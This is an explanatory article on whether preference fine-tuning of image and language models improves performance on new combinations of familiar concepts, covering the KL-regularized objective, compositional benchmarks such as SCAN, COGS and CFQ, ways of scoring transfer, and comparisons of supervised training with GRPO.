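# Testing whether preference fine-tuning generalizes to new combinations of familiar concepts

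## What preference tuning changes and what counts as a new combination

Preference fine-tuning, or preference tuning, trains a generative model to produce outputs that people rate higher, after the model has learned from a large body of text or images. The method became widely known through ChatGPT, and developers of image generators use it too. It usually improves a model on the prompts used in tuning. But people also ask for things that no tuning set contains, and many of those requests combine familiar things in unfamiliar ways.

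Suppose an image model's tuning prompts include "two green dogs" and "a red cat in a city", and a user then types "two red dogs in a city". The tuning covered dogs, the colour red, the number two and a city, but never all of them at once. If the model gets this picture right more often than it did before tuning, the tuning has generalized beyond its own examples. If the model improved only on the tuning prompts, the benefit is much narrower.

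Listing every possible request in advance is impractical, even with a small vocabulary. In *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2023) tuned an image generator on prompts such as "Two green dogs on the table". Their vocabulary of nine colours, six numbers, eight backgrounds and 25 objects allows 10,800 requests that name one of each. The team wrote 2,774 prompts in all.

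### From judgments to a changed model

In that study, the team used Stable Diffusion v1.5, a public text-to-image model, to generate up to 60 images for each prompt, about 27,500 in total. People then marked each image "good" if it matched the prompt and "bad" if it did not. They marked nearly equal numbers of images good and bad.

Lee and colleagues then trained a reward model, a small network that takes in an image and a prompt and predicts the human mark. They also trained it to pick out the true prompt ("red dog") from altered versions ("blue dog", "green dog"), so that it would respond to the words that matter. Finally, they trained the generator on its own images, with more weight on those that the reward model scored highly. They added a second loss term computed on ordinary pretraining images, because the tuning images alone lacked variety and led to overfitting.

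Language models go through much the same sequence. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps: train a model that can follow requests, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimize the language model against that reward model. To give a preference, a person usually compares two answers and picks the better one. A standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns these choices into scores. It assumes that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards. If the rewards are equal, the chance is 50%, and if A's reward is two points higher, it is about 88%.

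The score can come from something other than a model of human taste. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) tuned image generators on several kinds of reward. One was the file size of the image after compression, and another was a predictor of beauty fitted to 176,000 human ratings. For a third, a model described each image in words, and a program measured how closely the description matched the prompt.

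File size is an example of a verifiable reward, a score that a rule or program computes without a learned judge of preference. Lambert treats training on verifiable rewards as separate from preference tuning. In Lambert's account, preference tuning mostly changes style, with a smaller gain in capability, while verifiable rewards raise performance in areas such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. The distinction matters for evidence on new combinations because a program that checks for an exact answer works as well on an untried combination as on an old one, while a learned judge might not.

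### The objective, and where it stops

Most preference tuning pursues two aims at once: earn a high reward, and stay close to the model as it was. Write x for a prompt, y for an output, r(x, y) for the reward, π for the model under training and π₀ for the base model, meaning the model as it stood before the preference tuning. The objective is then to maximize

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(y | x) ‖ π₀(y | x) )

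The first term is the average reward over prompts from the tuning set and outputs from the model being trained. The second is the KL penalty. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and it is zero when the two are identical. The number β weights the penalty, so a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point and leaves it less room to increase reward.

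This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive in a few lines. Dividing by −β turns the maximization into a minimization. The reward then folds into the base model's probabilities, and what remains is a single KL divergence between the tuned model and a new target distribution, plus a constant that the tuning cannot affect. A KL divergence is smallest when its two distributions match, so the best possible tuned model is the target itself:

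π\*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies the base model's probability for each output by exp(reward/β), then divides by Z(x) so that the probabilities sum to one.

Suppose the base model draws "two red dogs in a city" correctly 20% of the time, and a correct picture earns a reward of 1 and any other picture 0. With β at 0.5, the ideal tuned model succeeds about 65% of the time. With β at 0.1, it almost never fails. But if the base model succeeds only once in a thousand tries, the ideal tuned model with β at 0.5 still succeeds less than 1% of the time. A picture that the base model could never produce stays at zero probability, because even ideal preference tuning only redistributes probability among outputs that were already possible.

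Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as updating beliefs on evidence, with the base model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. They also show that without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output, even when the reward is perfectly accurate, so variety disappears. Lambert reports that most implementations of tuning on human feedback still use a KL penalty in 2026. Related work on verifiable rewards does not always use one. For example, *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which trains a model to use tools in mathematics, omits the penalty and relies on a rule-based checker.

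The formula applies to each prompt separately. For any prompt, including "two red dogs in a city", a reward for every possible output determines an ideal distribution over outputs. But training averages over a limited set of prompts, drawn from a distribution "of our choosing", as Black and colleagues put it. Rafailov and colleagues derive the optimum for prompts in the dataset, assuming an idealized model whose behaviour on each prompt can vary independently of its behaviour on the others. Such a model could reach the maximum on the tuning prompts, and its score on the objective would be the same whether its outputs for all other prompts stayed unchanged or were ruined.

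Real networks lack that freedom because the same weights serve every prompt. An adjustment made for "two green dogs" will also shift what the model does with "two red dogs". The objective does not determine how large that shift is or whether it is in the right direction. Both depend on how the network represents number, colour and object.

Korbak and colleagues distinguish between having the wrong target and failing to reach the right one. On a new combination, the reward model may misjudge the picture, or the generator may produce the wrong picture even though the reward model would have judged it correctly. Theory offers limited help so far. Kong, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Learning by Analogy*, write that the data structures and principles behind this kind of generalization remain poorly understood. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*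 (2026) adds that existing analyses come largely from supervised or tightly controlled settings and do not directly address the effects of later tuning.

### Three ways to update a model

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example outputs one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It doesn't use scores or examples of worse answers to avoid.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of better and worse outputs, without a separate reward model or fresh samples during training. In the formula for the optimum, the ideal model is the base model reweighted by reward. DPO rearranges this formula so that the ratio of tuned to base probability can stand in for the reward. Training then raises this ratio for the better output relative to the worse one.

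*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on a language model for mathematics, introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the model produces a group of outputs, 64 in that paper. The algorithm then makes outputs with above-average reward for the group more likely and the others less likely. The group average replaces the second large network that earlier reinforcement learning methods trained for this comparison.

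GRPO can't learn from the reward when every output in a group is wrong. For example, if two of eight outputs are right, with a reward of 1 for right and 0 for wrong, each right output gets a weight of about +1.7 after scaling and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every output gets a weight of zero. Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, found that training with GRPO from scratch was unstable because correct outputs were so sparse, so they began with a round of SFT. In comparisons of this kind, the model "before" GRPO has therefore already had supervised training.

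The methods also train on outputs from different sources. SFT trains a model on text from another source, which may be very unlike what the model would write, whereas GRPO trains it only on its own attempts. Lambert describes work by Shenfeld and colleagues in which the loss of old skills closely tracked the KL divergence between the tuned model and its starting point, and reinforcement learning produced less divergence than SFT. This is a reason to expect reinforcement learning to do less damage to old skills, but a weaker reason to expect it to succeed on new combinations.

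### A definition of "new combination"

Fu and Liu trace the idea to a 1988 paper by Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, and to later work that treats recombining known parts as a hallmark of human thought. In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni turned it into a test, SCAN, in which a neural network translates commands such as "jump twice and turn left" into a sequence of actions. Researchers have since applied the idea in other fields. *Same Scene, Different Task* (2026), for example, considers robots that must recombine skills from their training.

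Fu and Liu give a definition precise enough to check. A primitive is a smallest part of a request, such as an object, a colour or an action. A rule is a way of joining primitives. A composition is a set of primitives together with the rule that joins them. A test is a fair test of new combinations when three conditions hold:

- C_train ∩ C_test = ∅ (no composition in the test occurred in training)
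- P_test ⊆ P_train (every primitive in the test occurred in training)
- R_test ⊆ R_train (every rule in the test occurred in training)

A request that passes all three has compositional novelty. In the SCAN example, a model might train on "jump twice after run" and "run and turn left", then be tested on "jump twice and turn left".

The definition is exact only once somebody has decided what the parts are. If the "a" in "a red cat in a city" counts as the number one, then tuning showed the full pattern of number, colour, object and place, and "two red dogs in a city" clearly fits the definition. If "a" is only grammar, the test prompt has one more slot than anything in the tuning set. Fu and Liu choose the parts separately for each of their four datasets.

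### What it is easily confused with

Papers use "unseen" and "out of distribution" to mean several different things. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a survey of research on language processing, lists compositional generalization as one of six types. Four other kinds of novelty appear often enough in work on tuned models to cause confusion.

An unseen primitive is a part that tuning never included. Lee and colleagues kept five objects, including the tiger and the wolf, for evaluation only, so their "unseen" prompts test new objects at least as much as new pairings. A well-known comparison of SFT with reinforcement learning has a similar problem. Lambert describes how Chu and colleagues trained models to navigate city streets with compass directions and then tested them with "left" and "right". Accuracy per step rose from 80.8% to 91.8% under reinforcement learning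 and fell to 1.3% under SFT. But the test used different words for the actions, so it fails the condition on primitives.

A longer combination has more parts than any example used in tuning. For instance, a model tuned on single objects might be tested on two red dogs, three blue cats and a green car. Some researchers count this as compositional generalization, and Fu and Liu include such length tests among their benchmarks. However, a model that joins any two parts correctly can still fail these tests because it loses track partway through a long output.

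Rewording a request does not create a new combination of concepts. For example, "a city street with a pair of red dogs" combines the same concepts as "two red dogs in a city", so it is not a new combination for a model tuned on the second prompt.

A change of domain is a change of subject, style or language. After tuning on questions related to two English-language mathematics benchmarks, the model in *DeepSeekMath* also improved on a Chinese one, from 84.6% to 88.8%. This is a real gain beyond the tuning data, but nobody controlled which combinations of skills the Chinese questions required, so it doesn't show whether tuning generalizes to new combinations.

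Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) included most of these in one experiment, reported in *Writing Weights or Training Them?*. They trained a small language model on two spatial puzzles, using SFT on worked solutions. In one puzzle, an observer on a map faces north, south, east or west, and the model must say whether a landmark is ahead, behind, left or right. The researchers withheld four of the 16 pairings of heading and answer, such as east with "right", but showed each heading and each answer with its other three partners, so the withheld pairings meet the definition of new combinations. In the other puzzle, about chains of relative positions, they withheld either certain sentence templates or the higher difficulty levels.

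| What was new in the test | Accuracy before this training | Trained without it | Trained with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence wording | 31% | 82% | 95% |
| Higher difficulty levels | 22% | 42% | 93% |
| Pairing of familiar heading and answer | 24% | 33% and 50% (two runs) | 100% |
| A neighbouring task, comparing distances | 92% and 94% (two versions) | 0–2% | not tested |

The models in the distance tests had trained on everything in the two puzzles. They answered distance questions as if they were position puzzles, and lost a skill that had been nearly perfect. On the new pairings, neither run differed significantly from the model before training. The model had both parts of a new pairing but used a familiar pairing instead. For an observer facing east, for example, an output would correctly give right as south but then label south "behind", which is true for someone facing north.

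This experiment used SFT on a model with 0.8 billion parameters, with a single training run per condition and just 32 items in the pairing test, so we can't use it to predict how preference tuning would perform. The higher difficulty levels also combine longer chains with more complicated stories. But a gap of 30 points or more between new wording and new pairings is hard to dismiss, and it is a good reason not to accept results on reworded prompts as evidence about new combinations.

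### New to the tuning, or new to the model

A combination is new only relative to some body of data. The survey of generalization research uses the term "locus" of a shift for the part of the modelling process in which the test data differ from earlier data. A tuned model has at least two possible loci, because a combination can be absent from just the tuning data or from the far larger pretraining data as well.

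Lee and colleagues use "unseen" for objects missing from the human feedback, and they note that the pretraining data would contain them. Stable Diffusion's pretraining data included images of tigers, and it may well have included an image of two red dogs in a city.

Researchers can check, with care, whether a combination is absent from the tuning data. Yang and colleagues compared their training puzzles with the test items and removed 1,378 that matched when the characters' names were ignored. Only one was an exact duplicate, so a plain text search would have missed the rest. Pretraining data is harder to check because, as Lambert points out, the developers of the most complex models have not released full details of how they train them. Even a public collection is hard to search, because a combination can appear in any wording, and a picture may show two red dogs under a caption that mentions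 neither their number nor their colour.

Comparing a model before and after tuning still works despite this problem, because both versions share the same pretraining. If the tuned model does better on combinations left out of tuning, then tuning caused the improvement. It may have done so by making the model better at joining parts, or by raising the probability of a picture that the base model had already learned whole, which is the kind of reweighting that the formula for the optimum describes. A developer who only wants more correct pictures may not care which happened. But showing that tuning teaches a model to combine requires parts that pretraining cannot have joined already. In practice, this means using invented words, artificial tasks, or a small model trained from scratch on data the researchers control.

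## How held-out prompts are chosen and how transfer is scored

A test of generalization uses prompts that researchers kept out of the tuning set to compare a model before and after tuning. How they choose those prompts affects what the comparison can show. In the grid below, "tuning" marks a pairing of object and colour that occurs in the tuning prompts, and "test" marks a pairing that occurs only in the test prompts. The tuning set also includes the prompt "a kite", with no colour.

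| | Red | Green | Blue | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | test | tuning | tuning | tuning |
| Cat | tuning | test | tuning | tuning |
| Car | tuning | tuning | test | tuning |
| Kite | test | test | test | test |

### Splitting the grid

A random split of the prompts will almost certainly leave every pairing in the tuning set, so it doesn't test transfer to new pairings. Suppose each of the 16 pairings in the grid comes in 20 settings, such as "a red dog on a beach" and "a red dog in a kitchen", which makes 320 prompts. If a researcher picks 80% of them at random for tuning and tests on the rest, no test prompt occurs in the tuning set, but each pairing appears there about 16 times. The chance that a given pairing is missing from the tuning set is roughly 0.2²⁰, or one in 100 trillion. Even if "a red dog on a beach" is held out, the model will have been tuned on red dogs in many other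 settings.

To hold out the red-dog cell, the researcher removes every tuning prompt that mentions a red dog, whatever the setting. The tuning data still includes red cats, red cars, and dogs in three other colours, so the red dog meets the definition of compositional novelty. The green cat and the blue car are held out in the same way and also meet it.

The kite row is held out. The tuning set includes kites but never with a colour, so the model has to apply what it learned about colouring other objects to kites. If the tuning set left out kites entirely, the row would test an unseen primitive instead. Zhang and Liu (2026) ran that kind of test in *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, tuning an image generator on prompts that used 60 object classes and left out 20 others.

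A test of longer combinations might tune a model on prompts with one coloured object each, then prompt it with "a blue dog, a red cat and a green car". All three pairings appear in the tuning prompts, but never together.

### SCAN: one dataset, very different scores

SCAN, the task of translating commands into actions, shows how much the train-test split matters. In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) generated all 20,910 commands that its grammar allows and trained networks on a random 80%. The best network translated 99.8% of the rest correctly. One test command was "jump opposite right after walk around right thrice". Each half of it occurred 83 times in the training commands, joined to something else. Even when the researchers trained on only 2% of the commands, every test command without an "and" or "after" also occurred in training, eight times on average.

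Lake and Baroni then trained networks on "jump" only by itself and on the other verbs in every kind of command. The best network got 1.2% of the held-out "jump" commands right. Adding eight longer "jump" commands to the training set raised this to 38%, and adding 32 raised it to 88%.

*Rearranging the Familiar* (Loula, Baroni and Lake, 2018) compared holding out a phrase with one verb to holding it out with every verb. When only "jump around right" was held out, a network scored 98.4% on it. When "around right" was held out for every verb, the score fell to 2.5%, even though training still included many examples of "around left" and plain "right". Including "around right" with just one verb in training was enough for almost perfect results on "jump around right". The network could use a the phrase with a new verb once it had practised it, but it couldn't work out the phrase from its two words.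 Both tests use familiar words in new combinations, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing which kind of combination the researchers held out.

SCAN's length split trains networks on answers of up to 22 actions and tests them on answers of 24 to 48. The best network scored 20.8%. *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020) points out that about 80% of the test commands contain a pattern such as "walk around left thrice", which needs 24 actions by itself and so never occurs in training. Many answers also stopped at the wrong point. When Lake and Baroni forced the best network to produce the right number of actions, its score rose to 60.2%. A low score on longer requests can therefore come from an unfamiliar pattern or from stopping at the wrong point, as well as from trouble combining familiar concepts.

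### COGS: words in new roles and structures in new places

*COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) uses sentences closer to ordinary English. A model must turn each sentence into a logical formula that states who did what to whom. The training set has 24,155 examples with deliberate gaps, and the test has 1,000 sentences for each of 21 kinds of gap.

Eighteen of these put a known word into a known structure where it did not appear in training. For example, "hedgehog" appears in only one training sentence, as the subject ("A hedgehog ate the cake"), and the test uses it as an object ("The baby liked the hedgehog"). The other three concern structure. In one, phrases like "the cake on the plate" occur only as objects in training and as subjects in the test. The remaining two nest phrases inside each other, up to two levels deep in training and three to 12 in the test.

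The networks scored 96–99% on new sentences like those in training and 16–35% on the gaps. *Structural generalization is hard for sequence-to-sequence models* (2022) argues that the word-level gaps amount to smart template filling and that the structural gaps are the better test. The overall average hides the difference between the two kinds, because a model that solved every word-level gap and no structural one would score 86%.

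The required form of the answer also affects scores. *ReCOGS* (2023) found that three incidental details of the notation for COGS formulas have a large effect. A model might interpret a new sentence correctly and still fail to write the formula in the required notation.

The networks in the original SCAN and COGS experiments were trained from scratch, so they could not have encountered the held-out combinations in pretraining, whereas a modern language model tuned on the same splits might have.

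### CFQ: measuring how new the combinations are

A request can be partly new. For example, "a red dog on a beach" can be new as a whole even when "red dog" is not. The definition of compositional novelty misses this because it sorts each request into new or not new. *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (Keysers, Schärli et al., 2019) proposed a graded measure. Its dataset, CFQ, contains 239,357 questions about films, people and companies, each with a matching database query. A program built every question from a set of rules and recorded which rules it used. The rules are the "atoms", or primitives, and the ways they join within a question are the "compounds".

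Let p be the share of an atom or compound in the training set and q its share in the test set. Two sums then measure how far the sets differ:

Atom divergence: D_A = 1 − Σ p^0.5 · q^0.5

Compound divergence: D_C = 1 − Σ p^0.1 · q^0.9

Each sum is a Chernoff coefficient, which measures the overlap between two distributions. It equals 1 when they are identical and 0 when they do not overlap, so a divergence ranges from 0 to 1.

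Keysers and colleagues keep atom divergence at or below 0.02. Otherwise a model that can combine familiar parts might still fail because some of those parts were rare in training. They maximize compound divergence so that the combinations are new.

For a simple case, suppose the training set is half red dogs and half blue cats, and the test set is half blue dogs and half red cats. Each object and colour is equally common in both sets, so atom divergence is 0. No pairing occurs in both, so compound divergence is 1. Now let blue dogs and red cats make up 1% of the training set. Compound divergence drops to 0.37. With an exponent of 0.5 it would still be 0.90. The small exponent on p makes the measure react strongly to whether a compound occurs in training at all, and much less to how often. (The real calculation also includes larger combinations and gives less weight to those that overlap.)

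An algorithm builds each split by adding questions one at a time to the training or test set, choosing each question to keep both divergences near their targets. The resulting splits have a compound divergence of about 0.70. Three types of network scored 97–99% on a random split and 15–19% on these splits. Across many splits, compound divergence explained 81–88% of the variation in accuracy, while differences in length explained 11–22%.

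The method needs a list of the parts in every example. A program can record this list when it generates artificial data, but ordinary data lack one. *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation* (2020) adapts the method to questions that were not generated by a program, taking the parts from the structured answers. It also relaxes the rule on atoms, requiring only that each occur in training at least once. *Sequential Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2024) uses the verb and noun labels of a video dataset. The method could also be applied to a set of tuning prompts for an image model, with objects, colours and counts as the atoms.

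### How held-out combinations leak back in

"A red dog and a blue cat" and "a blue cat and a red dog" describe the same picture, but a search for identical text treats them as different prompts. Flow-GRPO, a paper that applies GRPO to image generators, removed such reordered duplicates from its training set. Reordering can change the meaning of a prompt that includes a relation. "A cup left of an umbrella" differs from "an umbrella left of a cup" but means the same as "an umbrella right of a cup". A safer check converts every prompt into its parts and relations, written in a fixed order, and compares those.

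A held-out combination can also leak into training through the outputs. When Lake and Baroni showed "turn left" only by itself in training, a network scored 90% on longer commands that contained it, compared with 1.2% when they did the same with "jump". The action for turning left occurs in the answers to many other commands, such as "walk left", so the training outputs already combined it with other actions. Similarly, if "red dog" is held out, a tuning image for "a dog in a park" might still happen to show one.

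If the training and held-out prompts share a template, such as "a photo of a [colour] [object]", a model can succeed by filling slots in a sentence pattern it was trained on. But using new patterns in the held-out set does not guarantee new combinations. When Keysers and colleagues put all questions with the same pattern on one side of the split, the compound divergence was only 0.005, because nearly all the smaller combinations inside those patterns still occurred on both sides.

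Zhang and Liu tested a tuned image model on 59 prompts about objects that appeared in its training. Fifty of the exact prompts had also appeared in training and nine had not, and the model succeeded on 53% of attempts in both groups. Nine prompts is a small sample, but the equal success rates give no sign that the model had memorized particular prompts.

Finally, researchers leak information about the test into training if they choose the learning rate or stopping point by checking scores on held-out combinations. Keysers and colleagues recommend choosing settings on a random split instead.

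### Four measurements and two scores

The smallest useful experiment scores both the base model and the tuned model on seen prompts, meaning prompts like those used in tuning, and on held-out prompts. The base model is needed for comparison because the tuned model's high score on held-out prompts might come entirely from pretraining. If the held-out score doesn't improve after tuning, the scores on seen prompts show whether the tuning failed there too.

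Here is an invented result:

| Prompts | Base model | Tuned model | Gain | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen | 50% | 90% | 40 points | 0.80 |
| Held-out | 30% | 55% | 25 points | 0.36 |

The transfer ratio divides the held-out gain by the seen gain:

(55 − 30) / (90 − 50) = 25 / 40 ≈ 0.63

One score divides the gain on held-out prompts by the gain on seen prompts. Tuning added 40 points on seen prompts and 25 on held-out ones, so by this score nearly two-thirds of the benefit carried over. Another score, the share of headroom, divides each gain by the number of points the base model could still have gained. That was 50 points on seen prompts and 70 on held-out ones, so tuning closed 80% of the gap on seen prompts and 36% on held-out ones.

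Both scores are correct, and they differ because the two groups started from different success rates. A third comparison uses the formula for the ideal tuned model. If a correct picture earns a reward of 1 and any other picture 0, ideal tuning multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every prompt. Going from 50% to 90% multiplies the odds by nine, and the same factor would lift a prompt from 30% to 79%. The held-out prompts reached only 55%, so if the prompts within each group are of similar difficulty, the lower starting point doesn't explain the whole shortfall.

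The transfer ratio becomes erratic when the seen gain is small. For example, gains of two points on seen prompts and three on held-out ones give a ratio of 1.5, which may be just noise. The share of headroom has the same problem when the base model is already close to perfect. Researchers should therefore publish all four percentages along with any ratio.

Differences in room to improve can also be mistaken for differences in learning. In *UniEvo-VL*, Wu, Xing and colleagues (2026) divided prompts into hard and easy by how well their image model did on them before training. Afterwards, scores on the hard prompts had improved substantially, while scores on the easy ones had fallen by one to four points out of 100. The researchers caution against reading too much into this contrast, since the easy prompts had little room to improve.

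It's better to make the groups comparable from the start. A researcher can choose the held-out cells at random, then repeat the experiment with other cells held out, so that red dogs are a test pairing in one run and a tuning pairing in the next. Another option is to tune a second model on all the cells, including the held-out ones. If that model reaches only 60% on red dogs, then 55% is a strong result for a model that wasn't tuned on them.

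### What better parts would achieve by themselves

A model can improve on new combinations by getting better at the individual parts, without getting better at combining them. Suppose a request has k parts, the model gets each part right with probability p, and errors on different parts are independent. The probability of getting the whole request right is then p^k, which is called the independence baseline.

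| Parts in the request | Whole request right at p = 0.90 | Whole request right at p = 0.95 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 95% | 5 points |
| 2 | 81% | 90% | 9 points |
| 5 | 59% | 77% | 18 points |
| 10 | 35% | 60% | 25 points |

If tuning makes a model slightly more reliable at each part of a request, its success rate on ten-part requests rises from about 35% to 60%, even if it gets no better at combining parts. The rate rises for all ten-part requests, including those with combinations absent from the tuning data, so a reader who sees only the 25-point gain could easily mistake it for compositional learning.

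The same arithmetic can make progress look sudden. *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023) describes a toy model in which each basic ability has a fixed chance of appearing at every training step, and a combined ability needs all of them. With ten basic abilities, the chance that the combined one is present is 0.1% when each basic one has a 50% chance, 35% when each has a 90% chance, and 90% when each has a 99% chance.

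The p^k baseline, where p is the share of parts a model gets right and k is the number of parts in a prompt, comes close to some real results. For example, in *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025), the best image model got 85.3% of parts right but only 35.8% of whole prompts. Averaging p^k over the prompts, which have three to 10 parts, predicts 38%.

Other results fall above and below the baseline. In *Sanzaru* (2026), teams of AI models work out how to communicate and then cut the correct wires. They succeeded 79% of the time when the task needed one cut, so the baseline for five cuts is 31% (0.79⁵). They actually succeeded 52% of the time, because a team that managed the first cut could use the same method for the rest. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) tested pairs of instructions given to language models. About 12% of the pairs that a model could in principle satisfy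 together failed far more often than expected from the rates for the single instructions.

Averaging can also push a result above the baseline. Suppose a model gets every part right on half the prompts and 80% of parts right on the other half. Its average is 90%, which gives a baseline of 35% for ten-part requests. But it succeeds on all of the easy half and 11% of the hard half, or 55% overall, without any special skill at combining. Pooling different models has the same effect. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) found that 15 models, given eight instructions at once, followed 40.7% of them on average and all eight 5.7% of the time. The baseline is 40.7% to the eighth power, or less than 0.1%. Researchers should calculate the baseline separately for each model and each prompt, or at least for groups of similar prompts, before averaging.

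### Evidence of a skill at combining

To show that tuning improved how a model combines concepts, a researcher needs a gain that can't be explained by the model getting better at drawing each concept. For the prompt "a red dog and a blue cat", a picture of a blue dog and a red cat contains both animals and both colours but is still wrong. Suppose 90% of pictures contain all four concepts before tuning, but only 60% also put the colours on the right animals. After tuning, 90% still contain all four, and 80% also have the colours right. The model has not become better at including the concepts, so the gain must come from how it combines them. If these pairings were also absent from the tuning set, the improvement has carried over to new combinations.

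Zhang and Liu measured this on a public image model tuned with Flow-GRPO. They used 31 prompts about the position of two objects, such as "a cup left of an umbrella", each of which the base model had failed in all 32 attempts. In further sampling, the base model drew both objects in 28% of pictures and arranged them correctly in 5% of those. The tuned model arranged them correctly in 98% of the pictures that contained both. Because this comparison counts only pictures with both objects, an improved ability to draw the objects cannot explain the change.

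The starting figure of 5% is unusually low because the researchers selected prompts that the base model had failed. Across all the position prompts, the base model arranged the objects correctly in 39% of pictures that contained both, so the typical improvement is smaller, though still large. The model became better at combining if "left of" is a rule for joining objects, but if it is a primitive, as in GenEval 2, the model may have learned one part much better. Training on "left of" with some pairs of objects and testing it on held-out pairs would help to distinguish these explanations.

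### Controls

Preference fine-tuning exposes a model to more examples as well as to a reward, and the examples alone might produce the gain. Training an SFT model on the same data shows how much imitation alone achieves. Fu and Liu compare GRPO with SFT in this way. Their GRPO runs begin with a round of SFT, so a strict control would also continue the SFT run for as long as GRPO lasts. Otherwise, the extra training could explain the difference.

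One training run is not enough, because scores on new combinations vary much more between runs than ordinary test scores do. Kim and Linzen trained each type of network five times with different random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the examples. Scores on the COGS gaps had a standard deviation of six to eight points, while ordinary test scores barely varied. In one of Loula and colleagues' experiments, the average score was 48% and the standard deviation was 18 points. Studies of tuned image models often use too few runs. Zhang and Liu used a single seed for each of their own training runs, although Wu and colleagues repeated one of their experiments with three seeds and found a gain each time.

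Some prompts are much easier than others, so pictures of the same prompt are not independent evidence, and a confidence interval has to allow for a different choice of prompts. Zhang and Liu tested 100 position prompts with 32 pictures each, and the base model succeeded on 16% of the pictures. Treating all 3,200 pictures as independent would give a 95% confidence interval of about ±1.3 points. Zhang and Liu instead resampled whole prompts, keeping each prompt's pictures together, and got ±4 points. They also gave the base and tuned models the same prompts and starting noise, which removes some of the random variation from the comparison.

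Transfer should be scored with a different grader from the one that supplied the reward in training. Zhang and Liu's results depend on the object detector that Flow-GRPO used for its reward, and their prompt "a purple bear" shows how this can mislead. The base model drew a toy, which the detector classified as a teddy bear and marked wrong. A version tuned without a KL penalty drew an animal instead, which raised the score from zero to 100%, even though many people would have accepted the original picture.

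*Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) tests tuned image models on another benchmark, T2I-CompBench, using that benchmark's own graders and 300 prompts each for colour, position and number. This check is useful, but it changes both the prompts and the graders, so either could explain a smaller gain. Scoring the same held-out pictures with a second grader, or with people, would isolate the grader's effect.

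## Text tasks with exact answers: does training on parts teach the whole?

Most of the controlled evidence on new combinations comes from text tasks with one right answer, such as translating a command into a sequence of actions. Researchers usually train models on these tasks with a verifiable reward instead of human preferences, but the results are still relevant to preference tuning, which often uses the same algorithms. A program generates the tasks, so researchers know exactly which combinations the tuning data contains. Another program checks the answers, so a judge's mistakes can't produce an apparent gain or failure.

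Preference tuning depends on a learned reward model scoring new combinations correctly, and these tasks can't show whether it would. Each request in them has one correct answer, such as the translation of "jump twice and turn left," so they also leave out requests with many acceptable answers, such as a picture of two red dogs in a city.

### Reinforcement learning after supervised training

Fu and Liu compared SFT with GRPO on SCAN, COGS, CFQ and GeoQuery. In GeoQuery, a model must turn questions about geography, such as "What states border Texas?", into database queries. Fu and Liu trained two public models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, first with SFT and then with GRPO.

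The experiments used two rewards. The binary reward was 1 for an exactly correct answer and 0 otherwise. The composite reward gave partial credit for including the right primitives and for arranging them in the right pattern. For "jump twice and turn left", the pattern is A A B, so the answer "run run walk" earns full credit for the pattern and none for the primitives. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers, averaged over three runs.

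| Test | Llama: SFT | Llama: binary | Llama: composite | Qwen: SFT | Qwen: binary | Qwen: composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, longer commands | 11.9 | 18.5 | 23.4 | 18.4 | 22.7 | 21.8 |
| SCAN, "turn left" | 69.0 | 71.5 | 70.7 | 78.1 | 79.1 | 78.8 |
| COGS | 81.1 | 83.9 | 82.9 | 82.1 | 83.2 | 83.2 |
| GeoQuery, new query patterns | 50.4 | 52.5 | 52.1 | 73.7 | 75.3 | 77.9 |
| GeoQuery, longer queries | 43.2 | 45.9 | 46.2 | 28.2 | 32.1 | 33.8 |
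| CFQ, average of three splits | 81.1 | 83.1 | 83.9 | 78.7 | 80.5 | 80.8 |

GRPO beat SFT in every row, but outside the SCAN length test the gains were only about one to six points. Some of the improvement could come from the extra training.

Fu and Liu conclude that reinforcement learning helps most with longer outputs, which holds in percentage points but not as a share of the room for improvement left after SFT. With the binary reward, Llama gained 6.6 points on SCAN's longer commands and 4.0 on the hardest CFQ split. But SFT had left far more room for improvement on SCAN, so the gains were about 7% of the possible improvement on SCAN and 18% on CFQ.

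Even the best Llama model got only 23% of the longer commands exactly right, although its answers included 98% of the required actions and matched the correct pattern at 92% of positions. These answers have at least 24 actions, and one wrong action makes the whole answer wrong. GRPO's advantage was largest on answers of 24 to 26 actions, just beyond the maximum of 22 in training, and accuracy fell on longer ones.

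### Better first answers, few new ones

A model might improve because it can solve problems it couldn't before, or because it gives its best answer more often. To tell these apart, researchers sample several answers to each problem and measure pass@k, the share of problems with at least one correct answer in k attempts. Fu and Liu did this on two of their tests.

| Test | Training | Correct in 1 attempt | Correct at least once in 10 attempts |
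|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, longer commands | SFT | 11.0% | 23.8% |
| | GRPO, binary | 18.6% | 23.8% |
| | GRPO, composite | 23.9% | 24.4% |
| CFQ, hardest split | SFT | 77.9% | 83.3% |
| | GRPO, binary | 81.6% | 83.4% |
| | GRPO, composite | 83.4% | 83.6% |

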